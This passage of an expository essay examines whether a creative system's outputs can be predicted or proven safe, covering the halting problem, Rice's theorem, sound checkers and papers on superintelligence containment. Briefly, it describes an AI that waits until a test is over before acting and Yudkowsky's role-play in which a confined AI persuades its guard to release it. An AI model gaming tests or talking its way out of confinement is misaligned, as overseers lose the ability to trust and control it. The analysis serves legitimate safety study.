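# Whether a creative system's future outputs can be predicted or constrained in principle

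## What it means to predict, rule out or limit a creative system's output

A creative system is a person, group or program that produces ideas its makers did not put in and could not list beforehand. Mathematicians, research laboratories and some game-playing programs fit this description. Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that no one can prove in advance that such a system will never reach a given idea or take a given action. Others reply that engineers can choose programs they can prove safe, and that rules and barriers can limit what a system does even when nobody can foresee what it thinks. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that no method works for every program with the much stronger claim that nobody can ever prove a creative program safe.

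People who argue about this also tend to confuse four questions. Can we predict what the system will produce? Can we prove that it will never produce a particular output, X? Can we stop X if the system produces it? Can we put an upper limit on the chance of X?

People can limit a system's output without being able to predict it or rule anything out, as a live radio phone-in shows. The producer cannot predict what a caller will say and has no proof that the caller will not swear. But if the station transmits with a delay of a few seconds, the producer can cut a swear word before listeners hear it, and the record of past calls gives a fair idea of how often that will be necessary. The producer may still be too slow, so stations broadcast phone-ins without a guarantee, meaning a proof, from stated assumptions, that a system will never do a specified thing.

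### Ideas, expressions and acts

An output X can be an idea, an expression of the idea or an act. A chemist may think of a poison, write down how to make it, and make it. Nobody can stop the thought, but an editor can refuse to print the recipe and a supplier can refuse to sell the ingredients. Limiting the chemist's acts may not be enough, because someone else may use the printed recipe.

A program's output can be an action as well as an expression. The same text that a program displays on a screen can move money or chemicals if someone connects the output to a bank account or a laboratory robot. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that new creations can have harmful as well as useful applications, and that the danger grows when the system that makes them also takes immediate action in its environment.

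The best-known impossibility claim concerns only ideas. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch holds that no one could prove what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) will never think. By AGI he means a program that thinks as people do. Even if he is right, extending the claim to what such a program will never do takes further argument.

### Programs, states and proofs

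A program is a list of instructions exact enough for a machine to follow without judgement. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained this with the example of a human clerk who calculates from a book of rules, has unlimited paper, and may not depart from the rules in any detail. A digital computer's memory replaces the paper and also holds the rules. The machine's state is everything its memory and working parts contain at one moment.

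Turing's smallest example is a wheel with three positions. It clicks round one position every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one of the three positions. The wheel's position is its state, and the lever supplies the input. The wheel is deterministic, meaning that its present state and the input allow only one next state. Anyone who has the table of rules, the starting position and the inputs can work out its entire future.

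Turing thought this kind of prediction more practical than predicting the physical universe, where the displacement of one electron might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A machine that moves in definite steps does not magnify small errors in that way, but it may have a great many states. The wheel has three, while Turing estimated that the computer then working at Manchester had about 2^165,000.

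A computer can follow a table, so one computer with enough memory and a suitable program can mimic any machine of this type. Turing called such computers universal. Whether they could also mimic a person is less settled. Turing conceded that the nervous system does not move in definite steps, but thought a digital computer could still give the right sort of answers. Fox (2024) defends a stronger thesis in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, that an idealised computer can calculate anything that any physical process can. Nobody can prove this as a theorem, so he offers it as a belief that physics supports. Deutsch relies on a similar principle when he says that human brains can think anything an AGI can, given enough time and memory. If Fox and Deutsch are right, results about programs also apply to people.

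A proof is a chain of reasoning from stated assumptions in which each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. Unlike testing, a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, the lamp on Turing's wheel lights in only one position, and if nobody touches the lever, every click moves the wheel to a different position. So if the lamp is lit after one click, it is never lit after the next, however long the wheel turns.

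This settles the question only for the wheel as the table describes it, because a real wheel's axle can jam. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors in its conclusions. He noted that abstract machines are free of errors of functioning only by definition. Every guarantee about a physical system includes some assumption that the system works as designed.

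Fox calls certainty about a machine's behaviour "a tremendously high bar", because it requires a formal proof based on descriptions of the machine and of what people want from it. He says such proofs may be possible for some systems and some wishes. The general case is harder, since no procedure can decide for every program even whether it will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem.

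### Safety and liveness properties

Computer scientists distinguish two main classes of requirement that they might try to prove. A safety property requires that something never happens. For example, the lights in the two directions at a crossroads must never be green at the same time (Surfing Complexity, *A liveness example in TLA+*, 2024). A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as a red light turning green.

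Safety and liveness differ in the evidence that can show a breach. A single photograph of two green lights shows that the crossroads has failed, but a driver stuck at a red light cannot show that it will never change, because it may only be slow. In the university lecture slides *Formal Specification*, Tripakis (2019) states that a finite record of a system's behaviour can show a breach of safety, while only an infinite record can show a breach of liveness.

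"The system will never do X" is a safety property, whether or not X would hurt anyone. As the software newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every such property. Guaranteeing that a system will never do X is harder when people also want it to keep producing new ideas.

They must also be able to define X. "Both lights are green" is exact enough to reason about, but "a dangerous idea" first needs a specification, an exact statement of which ideas count. Fox treats the difficulty of stating human wishes precisely enough as a separate obstacle that comes before any attempt at proof.

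### Surprise from a machine that follows rules

Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of the view that a machine which only follows instructions will never produce anything its makers did not put in. In her 1840s notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, she wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

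Turing took up Lovelace's remark a century later. He thought it fairly reflected the evidence she had but did not prove that machines could never originate anything. He answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, by writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He attributed that objection to the false assumption that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences, when a person can know a machine's rules without knowing everything that follows from them.

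Turing's surprise at what machines did is weak evidence that they were creative. He admitted that his surprises came largely from hurried calculation, and a wrong guess about a voltage reveals more about the guesser than about the machine. He expected critics to object that the creative act lay in his own surprise, and replied that surprise requires such an act whether its cause is a machine, a book or another person. His reply weakens the objection but doesn't show that the machine originated anything.

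Turing's point about prediction is much stronger. He had written a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number. Turing knew every line of the program, but an outsider who had seen only its outputs could not predict new ones.

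Someone with the text of the program could have predicted its output by running it, but that is a slow way to predict. Determinism means that a given start and given inputs lead to only one future, but it doesn't guarantee a faster way to find that future. Sometimes there is a shortcut. For example, the position of Turing's wheel after a million clicks can be found with one division by three. For many programs, nobody knows a quicker way than carrying out the steps.

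Deutsch argues that an AGI does not need true randomness. If it used a random generator, it would still be an AGI after its makers replaced the generator with a deterministic imitation, so the discussion can assume that the program is deterministic. He accepts that ordinary AI programs are also hard to predict without running them, but distinguishes this from his further claim that no proof can exclude an idea in advance for a thinking program. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

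### Three definitions of creativity

Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". Something may be new to its creator or new in history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to knitting is creative in the personal sense, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

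Boden describes three ways in which people produce new ideas. They combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, explore what an existing style of thought allows, or change the style. The third matters most for ruling out outputs. A style makes some thoughts impossible. For example, someone writing limericks will not produce iambic pentameter. While a system keeps to one style, it will not produce anything that style excludes. This no longer holds once the system can alter the style, and Boden reports that a few programs can already rewrite their own rules.

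Deutsch sets a narrower test. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he defines thinking as creating explanations, which people do by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Their goals are also guesses, which they can revise as they go. By this definition, a program that pursues a goal it cannot question does not think, however good its results.

Hughes and colleagues make no mention of explanations or goals in their definition. They define an "open-ended" system, one whose output stays novel to an observer and yet learnable. The observer watches a series of products and tries to predict later ones. Write L(t, T) for the observer's average error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

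L(t, T′) > L(t, T),

so that something harder to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

L(t′, T) < L(t, T),

so that a longer look at the past always improves the prediction. A television showing random noise fails the test for novelty. Once the viewer has learned how the noise is distributed, only chance remains, and the averaging removes it.

Hughes and colleagues' leading example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, a program that reached a superhuman level at the board game Go, in part by playing against itself. After enough training, it played in ways that were new to experts. People could improve their results against it by learning from its play, but it kept finding new ways to beat them. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues judged that the large language models of the day were not open-ended, because they were trained on a fixed body of data and an observer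 who could model that data would eventually stop finding anything new in their output. They allowed that retraining on fresh data, or putting new material in the prompt, might change that.

An open-ended system is unpredictable to its observer by definition, but it need not produce every possible output. Hughes and colleagues note that novelty and learnability "give no guarantee of coverage". For example, researchers found strategies that beat copies of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. An open-ended system can also keep producing novelty within strict limits, as AlphaGo could keep astonishing professionals without ever making an illegal move.

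Hughes and colleagues would count a proof that AlphaGo never breaks the rules as a guarantee about a creative system, and Boden probably would too. For Deutsch, the proof would have no bearing on creative systems, because AlphaGo cannot question its goal.

### A chess engine, a number generator and a mathematician

The tree of possible continuations from any chess position is finite but far too large for a program to search in full. Deutsch describes progress in chess engines as confining the search to ever fewer promising branches. Someone with an exact copy of the engine and its settings can predict its next move by running the copy. An opponent without a copy generally cannot predict the engine's moves, because a player who always could would be able to play as well as the engine.

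Ruling out illegal moves by a game-playing engine is easy. If the engine lists the legal moves and then picks one from the list, a proof that the list is always correct guarantees that the engine will never play an illegal move. A separate checker can also stop an illegal move before it reaches the board. Ruling out defeat is far harder because it requires facts about the whole tree of possible games. Match results give an estimate of how often the engine loses, but only against opponents like those it has already played.

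A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series that looks random. Anyone with the seed and the program can reproduce the series, but if the generator is good, someone without them cannot predict it. Turing gave the simple example of a machine whose choices depend on the digits of pi, and said that an observer could not normally tell it from a machine with a true random element.

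If the program's last step doubles whatever whole number the earlier steps produce, we can still prove that every output is even without knowing anything else about those steps. A filter can discard any number on a forbidden list. If the generator works properly, its outputs are spread evenly over the range, so the chance of a given number is also easy to state. Few people would call such a generator creative, and Boden compares mere random combination to shaking marbles in a bag.

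A mathematician's output is much harder to predict, because nobody has a description of her state from which to run a copy of her or begin a proof about her thoughts. Hughes and colleagues cite "Eureka moments", when a person suddenly sees a problem in a new way, and consider a series of these, each building on the last, open-ended even to the person who has them. Still, some facts about her output are certain. She will never write a valid proof that there is a largest prime number, because Euclid showed that there is none, though she may write an invalid proof, believe it is correct and publish it.

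A referee can hold back a mathematician's paper, but no one can block her idea before she has it. Someone might estimate her chance of solving a famous conjecture by counting how often people have solved problems of that kind. This method doesn't work for an idea that nobody has yet conceived, because there are no past cases to count. Hughes and colleagues, who say they are speaking loosely, connect open-ended systems with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which an observer has no odds to attach to an outcome.

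## The proof that no general test can clear every safe program

If a program's last step doubles a whole number, we can prove that the program never outputs an odd one. But results from the 1930s show that no general test can work out, for every program, whether it will ever print a given idea X. These results apply to all programs, creative or not, and assume only that a program may use as much time and memory as it needs.

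### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop. Many cases are easy. A program that adds two numbers stops, and a program whose only instruction is to repeat that instruction does not. But the problem is undecidable, which means no procedure can answer it correctly in finite time for every program and input.

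To prove this, suppose that someone has written such a procedure, a program called D.

1. D takes the text of a program and an input for it, and outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". A program's text is only a string of symbols, so it can serve as an input, even for the same program.
2. Anyone who has D can write another program, G. Given the text of any program P, G first uses D to find out whether P stops when its input is P's own text.
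3. If D outputs "stops", G enters an endless loop. If D outputs "runs forever", G stops.
4. Now run G on its own text. If D outputs "stops" for this case, G runs forever. If D outputs "runs forever", G stops. D is wrong either way.

So D cannot exist. The proof assumes nothing about how D works, so a cleverer design would also fail, on a different G. But each G is a counterexample only to the D inside it, and some other procedure may well give the right answer about that G.

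Writers usually credit Turing with this result. The lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, for example, says he found that no machine could settle the halting problem. According to *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024), his 1936 paper neither states nor proves this result, and nothing like G appears there. Turing instead proved that no procedure can decide whether a machine will ever print a certain symbol. The two results are easy to convert into each other, since a machine can print a special symbol to mark that it has stopped. The correction is useful here because Turing's original question is very close to asking whether a program will ever print X.

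### From stopping to printing X

Take any machine M and any input w, and write this program:

*Run M on w without showing its output. If M stops, print X.*

The program prints X if M stops on w, and otherwise prints nothing. We can write it without knowing whether M stops. If a general test for "never prints X" existed, we could apply it to this program and learn whether M stops on w. Doing this for every M and w would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such test exists.

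The argument holds for any X, whether a recipe for poison or the word "hello", so specifying X exactly does not make a general test possible. Searching the program's text for an instruction to print X doesn't work either, because a program may contain the instruction and never run it, or may assemble X from separate letters.

In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice published a much more general result. Every program computes a function, which gives an output for each input on which the program stops and no output for the others. As Fox states Rice's theorem, a property of computable functions is decidable if and only if every computable function has it or none does. Some computable functions give the output X for at least one input and others never give it, so no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes ever gives X.

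The proof reuses the same trick. Let Z be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that its function lacks the property. Let Q be a program whose function has it. We can build a new program that first runs M on w without producing output and then, if M stops, treats its own input exactly as Q would. If M stops, the new program computes the same function as Q and has the property. If M never stops, it computes the same function as Z and lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If Z's function has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

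Fox stresses that the theorem does not prevent anyone from settling a particular case. Some writers on AI safety are unclear about this. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) derives from Rice's theorem that evaluating any nontrivial alignment property "of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable". (A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation.) The claim is wrong if it is about one machine and one yes-or-no question, because either a procedure that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" gives the right answer. The difficulty is knowing which, and Rice's theorem does not establish whether a proof about that machine exists.

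### What Alfonseca and colleagues proved about harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the construction to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that reports whether a program R will harm humans when run on input D, the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), lets R run if and only if Harm reports that it will not harm humans.

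The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary machine T on an input I and then runs a procedure that harms humans. T has no connection to the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself, and HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. A program that computed Harm, which determines whether a program R harms humans when run on data D, for every R and D would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

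Alfonseca and colleagues extend this theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, may receive any input from the world, and has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem in every case, and that total containment is "in principle, impossible".

This conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy that stops the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act whenever it would not. Locking the machine away permanently would prevent the harm but not meet this definition, and they note that it would also forgo the machine's benefits. A strategy that blocks every harmful act and some harmless ones does not meet it either. So the theorem rules out a perfect filter, but not every way of preventing harm. Alfonseca and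 colleagues say that in practice the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. They do not consider that a filter could sometimes refuse a harmless program but never pass a harmful one.

The proof also depends heavily on its assumption about simulation. If a machine runs whatever program people give it and lets that program act on the world, then no general procedure can identify all the inputs that lead to harm, even though the machine never changes. But the risk of harm is clear without computability theory, because someone could give such a machine a harmful program. A machine can also simulate a program without acting on the result, as a computer can simulate a missile launch without launching anything, so the ability to simulate every program does not determine which actions a machine can take.

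Alfonseca and colleagues discuss formal verification, in which engineers prove facts about programs from restricted classes, such as those used in train scheduling. They reject it for superintelligence because such a machine would run programs in a Turing-complete language and take the whole state of the world as input. The first reason is weak, since people write programs in Turing-complete languages every day that are easy to prove safe, and engineers can choose to build one of those. The second is stronger, because a proof has to cover every possible input. They also admit that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but computability theory does not settle whether it would be.

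### Fox's objection to the use of Rice's theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which they state as covering any nontrivial property of a Turing machine. Fox objects that this is too broad. Having exactly ten states is a nontrivial property, since some machines have it and others do not, but anyone can decide it by counting the states.

Fox calls a set of machines a trait. A trait is semantic if, whenever one machine has it, so does every other machine that computes the same function. Otherwise it is syntactic. Rice's theorem shows that every nontrivial semantic trait is undecidable. The theorem doesn't cover syntactic traits, but some of them are undecidable too, so showing that a trait is syntactic doesn't show that it is decidable.

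He argues that intelligence is probably syntactic, because it depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the answers were. Adding pointless loops to a program makes it slower without changing the function it computes, so no trait that requires a fixed speed can be semantic. Fox makes a similar argument about containment. A machine could write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then produce a harmless output. Anyone watching the tape could read the secret, even though the machine computes the same function as one that never wrote it down.

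Fox is right about Rice's theorem, and his objection undermines the claim that nobody could decide whether a machine is intelligent. It weakens the result about harm much less, because HaltHarm reduces the halting problem directly to a question about actions, without relying on Rice's theorem. The same construction works for Fox's stricter idea of containment if we replace the harmful act with leaking a secret, as long as simulating T leaks nothing itself. Fox also accepts that containment is undecidable if it concerns outputs alone, and nothing in his paper suggests that a general test for "never prints X" is possible.

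He still suspects that containment is undecidable, and cites five role-playing experiments in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade the person guarding him to let him out. Yudkowsky succeeded in three. This is evidence that people can be persuaded, but it has no bearing on whether a procedure could decide which machines are contained.

### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

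A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every program that has it and never for a program that lacks it. The procedure may run forever on programs that lack the property. "Prints X" is confirmable because a procedure can run the program and output yes if X appears. If the program takes inputs, the procedure can try the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, and so on, eventually reaching every step of every run.

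"Never prints X" is not confirmable. If it were, we could alternate single steps of the procedure that confirms "prints X" and the one that confirms "never prints X". Every program has one property or the other, so one of the procedures would eventually confirm its property. Together they would form the general test we have just shown to be impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, develops this asymmetry for programs that an AI system writes and a gatekeeper must judge. To show that a program breaks the rule, the gatekeeper needs only the number of the step where it does so, and anyone can check this by running the program that far. Some programs that obey the rule have certificates, such as a proof that the program only ever prints even numbers, but no system of checkable certificates can cover all of them.

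Some rules are harder to check than prohibitions because neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed. One example is a liveness property, such as the rule that a program must eventually answer every customer. Answers to a thousand customers don't guarantee an answer to the next, and a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow. Pérez-Acle proves the same about a confidentiality rule that requires a program to publish the same series of outputs whichever of two secrets it holds. Two series that agree so far may differ later, and one that seems to have stopped before the other may only be slow.

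He also finds that a rule about visible behaviour can be confirmed exactly when a finite record can settle that a program complies and a machine can list all such records. "The program publishes a signed statement before it acts" can be confirmed, because nothing the program does later can undo its compliance. A prohibition can never be confirmed, because a program that has not yet acted has broken no prohibition but may still break one later.

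### A short program that nobody can yet clear

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, and have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. Pérez-Acle uses it to write a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. We can let the forbidden action be printing X.

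A tiny program can check the even numbers above 2 in order and print X if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is a few lines long, and a student could explain every instruction. The program never prints X if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so nobody can certify it today, because a certificate would amount to a proof of the conjecture. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and found no violation. He also ran a similar program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and it reached a violation at step 1,001. A finite test can find a violation only within the steps it runs, so it cannot rule out a later one.

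The Goldbach program shows that a general test for "never prints X" would also have to settle open problems in mathematics, including any conjecture that a single counterexample would refute. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to prove safe, because a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would also prove this one safe.

### The safe program that a given checker must miss

An engineer might give up on a perfect test and ask only for a sound checker, meaning one that never certifies a program that prints X. Such a checker may refuse safe programs, answer "don't know" or run forever. A checker that refuses everything is sound but useless, so the engineer will want one that certifies as many safe programs as possible.

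However good the checker is, there is a safe program that it fails to certify, and we can write that program down. Let C be any sound checker and let q be this program:

*Run C on the text of q. If C certifies that q never prints X, print X. Otherwise, do nothing.*

If C certifies q, then q prints X, so C has certified an unsafe program and is not sound. A sound C therefore does not certify q, which means that q never prints X and is a safe program that C fails to certify. This also holds if C runs forever on q, because q then runs forever too, without printing X. The argument assumes that C does not itself print X while q is running it.

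The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general theorem showing that a program can refer to its own text, as q does, and programmers often write programs that print their own text for the challenge. Pérez-Acle built a q for each of four simple sound checkers, one of which certifies a program only if its text contains no forbidden instruction. None of the four certified its q, and no q performed the forbidden action within 100,000 steps. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and each q was only about 940 characters longer than its checker. In general, q is about as long as the checker plus a fixed amount, so the program that a checker misses need not be much more complicated than the checker.

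Adding q to a list of approved programs does not solve the problem, because the checker and its list together form a new checker that misses a different safe program. Every sound checker misses infinitely many safe programs. If one missed only finitely many, an engineer could add them all to the list and get a sound procedure that confirms every program that never prints X, which is impossible.

#### The link to Gödel

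Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* recounts that the mathematician David Hilbert had wanted a "mechanical procedure" for deciding whether a proof obeys the rules. With such a procedure, any formal system can serve as a checker. The checker goes through all possible proofs one by one and certifies a program when it finds a proof that the program never prints X.

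We can now build q for this checker. If the system proves that q never prints X, the checker will find the proof and q will print X. But the system can follow a finite run of a program step by step, so it can also prove that q does print X, which makes it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof that q never prints X, even though q never does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* applies this result to AI and concludes that any verifier based on a fixed formal system must either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates.

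Yet we have just proved that q is safe, using the extra assumption that the checker is sound. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) centres on this point. It considers an AI system that judges whether programs stop on every input and may answer "don't know". The system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. People who trust an accurate system can prove in a few lines that a certain self-referring program always stops, but the system can never output this. Panigrahy and Sharan define human-level reasoning as solving every case that a human can provably solve, so by their definition no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. They extend the result from stopping to harmful behaviour, provided that running the AI system is not itself harmful.

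The people in Panigrahy and Sharan's example certify q by using an assumption that the checker did not use, rather than through any special insight. A second program that started from the same assumption could also certify q, so one checker's failure to certify a program does not mean that the program can't be proved safe. Panigrahy and Sharan do not argue, as some philosophers have, from Gödel's theorem that human minds surpass all machines. They report the standard objection to that argument, which is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

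### Real machines have finite memory

The proofs so far allow a program unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A deterministic machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it receives no input and runs for 2^m steps without printing X, it must have been in some state twice, so it is repeating itself and will never print X. In principle, then, a checker can decide whether any such machine will ever print X by running it for 2^m steps.

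This is hopeless in practice for all but the tiniest machines. Even 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes, have 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. A working computer also receives new input and can write to external storage, so its own memory does not limit it in the way the argument requires.

A clever checker might avoid running the machine and reason from its text instead. This often works, but it cannot always work, and a time limit makes it possible to say how badly it can fail. Suppose the question is only whether a program prints X within its first T steps. This is decidable, because the checker can run the program for T steps and look. Let D be any checker that always answers this question correctly, and write the following program, d:

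*Run D on the text of d, with the time limit T. If D answers that d will not print X in time, print X. Otherwise, stop without printing anything.*

If D answers early enough for d to act on the answer before step T, the answer is wrong, whichever it is. D is always correct by assumption, so it must use up nearly all the available time. Pérez-Acle's version of the theorem is that if D takes t steps to judge d, then

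t ≥ T/c

for all large T, where c is a constant that depends on D. This assumes a computer that can run D inside another program with no more than a constant-factor slowdown. The program d is also very short, because only the number T in its text grows with the time limit. For a limit of a trillion steps, writing T takes about 40 bits. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar theorem for checkers that may abstain. If such a checker is accurate and finishes slightly before the time limit, it must answer "don't know" about a program that people who trust it can settle with a short proof.

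The theorem means that an always-correct checker that reads programs before they run cannot, in the worst case, be much faster than running them in isolation. A checker can be faster if it sometimes abstains or makes mistakes. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs of this type, with eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half of it and one that searched the text for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

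The same reasoning applies to finite machines if we set T to 2^m. Any checker that is always right about machines with m bits of memory must take on the order of 2^m steps on some of them. It also needs more than m bits of memory, apart from a constant, since otherwise a machine of that size could run the checker on its own text and do the opposite of the checker's prediction.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, proposed a related idea called computational irreducibility. He studied very simple programs, such as those that update a row of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Some produce patterns so irregular that nobody has found a faster way to work out a later row than computing all the rows before it. Wolfram believes many natural systems are like this too.

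The time-budget theorem is proven, but it covers only the worst case, a program written to defeat a particular checker. Wolfram's idea concerns ordinary systems that nobody designed to be difficult, and in most cases the evidence for it is that people have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one. Even if there is no shortcut to a program's final number, a program that doubles that number has a provable limit on its output.

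### How often random programs break a rule late

All these impossibility proofs use specially constructed programs, so they don't show how often ordinary programs cause the same trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple model of a computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He then measured how often a short test run passed a program that would later perform the forbidden action.

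Only 1.6% of the programs ever performed it, and most of those did so almost at once, after a median of two to six steps depending on program length. The table gives results for the longest programs, which had 24 instructions.

| Length of the test run | Share of unsafe programs that the test wrongly passed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |

Running each of the 2.2 million programs for 64 steps missed two unsafe ones, and running them for 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions that use two memory registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program in that set performed the forbidden action by step 6.

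He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". The figures support this for the population he studied, but there are several reasons not to rely on them beyond it. The paper is a preprint with a single author. He left out programs whose behaviour his methods could not settle, and a program that breaks the rule very late is more likely than most to be among them. The error at eight steps also rose steadily with program length, from zero for the shortest programs to 30.2% for the longest, and even the longest are tiny compared with real software.

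The most serious problem is that random programs are a poor model of what a creative system would write. People and learning programs write instructions for a purpose, which sometimes involves waiting. A calendar program that sends a message on 1 January does nothing visible for months, and so does malicious software with a timer. If a system has information about the test and would gain by passing it, it can wait until the test is over. Pérez-Acle accepts that other populations of programs would give different rates, and says that his simulations do not estimate how deployed AI systems behave.

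### Three claims of increasing strength

The proofs in this section support two claims about safety, and people often take them to support a third.

The weakest claim is that no test gives the right answer for every program. The undecidability of the halting problem establishes this for "never prints X", and Rice's theorem establishes it for every nontrivial property of the function a program computes.

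The self-referring program q proves that every sound checker fails to clear some safe program. This is stronger than the claim that no perfect test exists, which follows because a perfect test would be a sound checker that cleared every safe program. In practice, anyone who insists on never passing an unsafe program has to accept a conservative check, which also refuses some safe programs.

Computability theory does not establish the strongest claim, that nobody can ever prove a creative program safe. It shows that for every sound checker there is a safe program that the checker fails to certify, but the program depends on the checker. No safe program is missed by every sound checker, because a checker that certifies that one program and rejects all others is sound. Nobody can rely on such a checker without first knowing that the program is safe, which normally takes a proof, and for some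 programs, like the Goldbach program, nobody has one. But none of these theorems is about creativity, and none shows that creative programs in particular must lack such a proof.

If AlphaGo is creative, a proof that it never makes an illegal move is a counterexample to the strongest claim. Deutsch does not consider AlphaGo creative, so he needs a separate argument that thinking itself makes such a proof impossible, because this does not follow from the halting problem.

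## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict what people will discover in future. If he was right, this would limit prediction of creative systems in particular, whereas the halting problem concerns all programs, including those that never produce a new idea.

### The five steps

Popper aimed his argument at historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its later stages. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism is a leading example. According to *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (2024), Popper wanted to remove the intellectual backing for revolutionary politics. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he set out the argument in five steps:

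1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism fails in its basic aim.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and a limited food supply. Malthus could not have known how far later discoveries would increase food production. His case shows how a discovery can overturn a forecast, though it doesn't prove that all such forecasts must fail.

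Popper accepted some social predictions. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his concession that economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. His argument applies only to the extent that new knowledge may affect the outcome. Some facts about the future do not depend on new discoveries. For example, everyone who will be twenty years old in ten years has already been born.

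Most of the dispute is about step 2. Popper thought it convincing in itself, because people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

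This objection succeeds against the slogan. The critic accepts that people will probably go on making discoveries, but that is a conjecture from experience, not a truth of logic. Popper admitted that the slogan was not a proof. He said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

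### A machine that tries to predict its own results

Popper published the first version of this proof in 1950, in a two-part paper on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics. He included a later version in *The Open Universe*, which he had largely finished by 1962 but did not publish until 1982. He was arguing against the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who claimed in 1814 that an intelligence with complete knowledge of the laws of physics and of every particle's position and motion could calculate the entire future. Popper wanted to show that no predictor inside the world could do this even if the physics of Laplace's day were correct, so his argument doesn't depend on chance events in quantum physics.

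Suppose a machine follows fixed rules and never makes an error. At nine o'clock its owners give it a full description of its own state and ask what it will print at ten.

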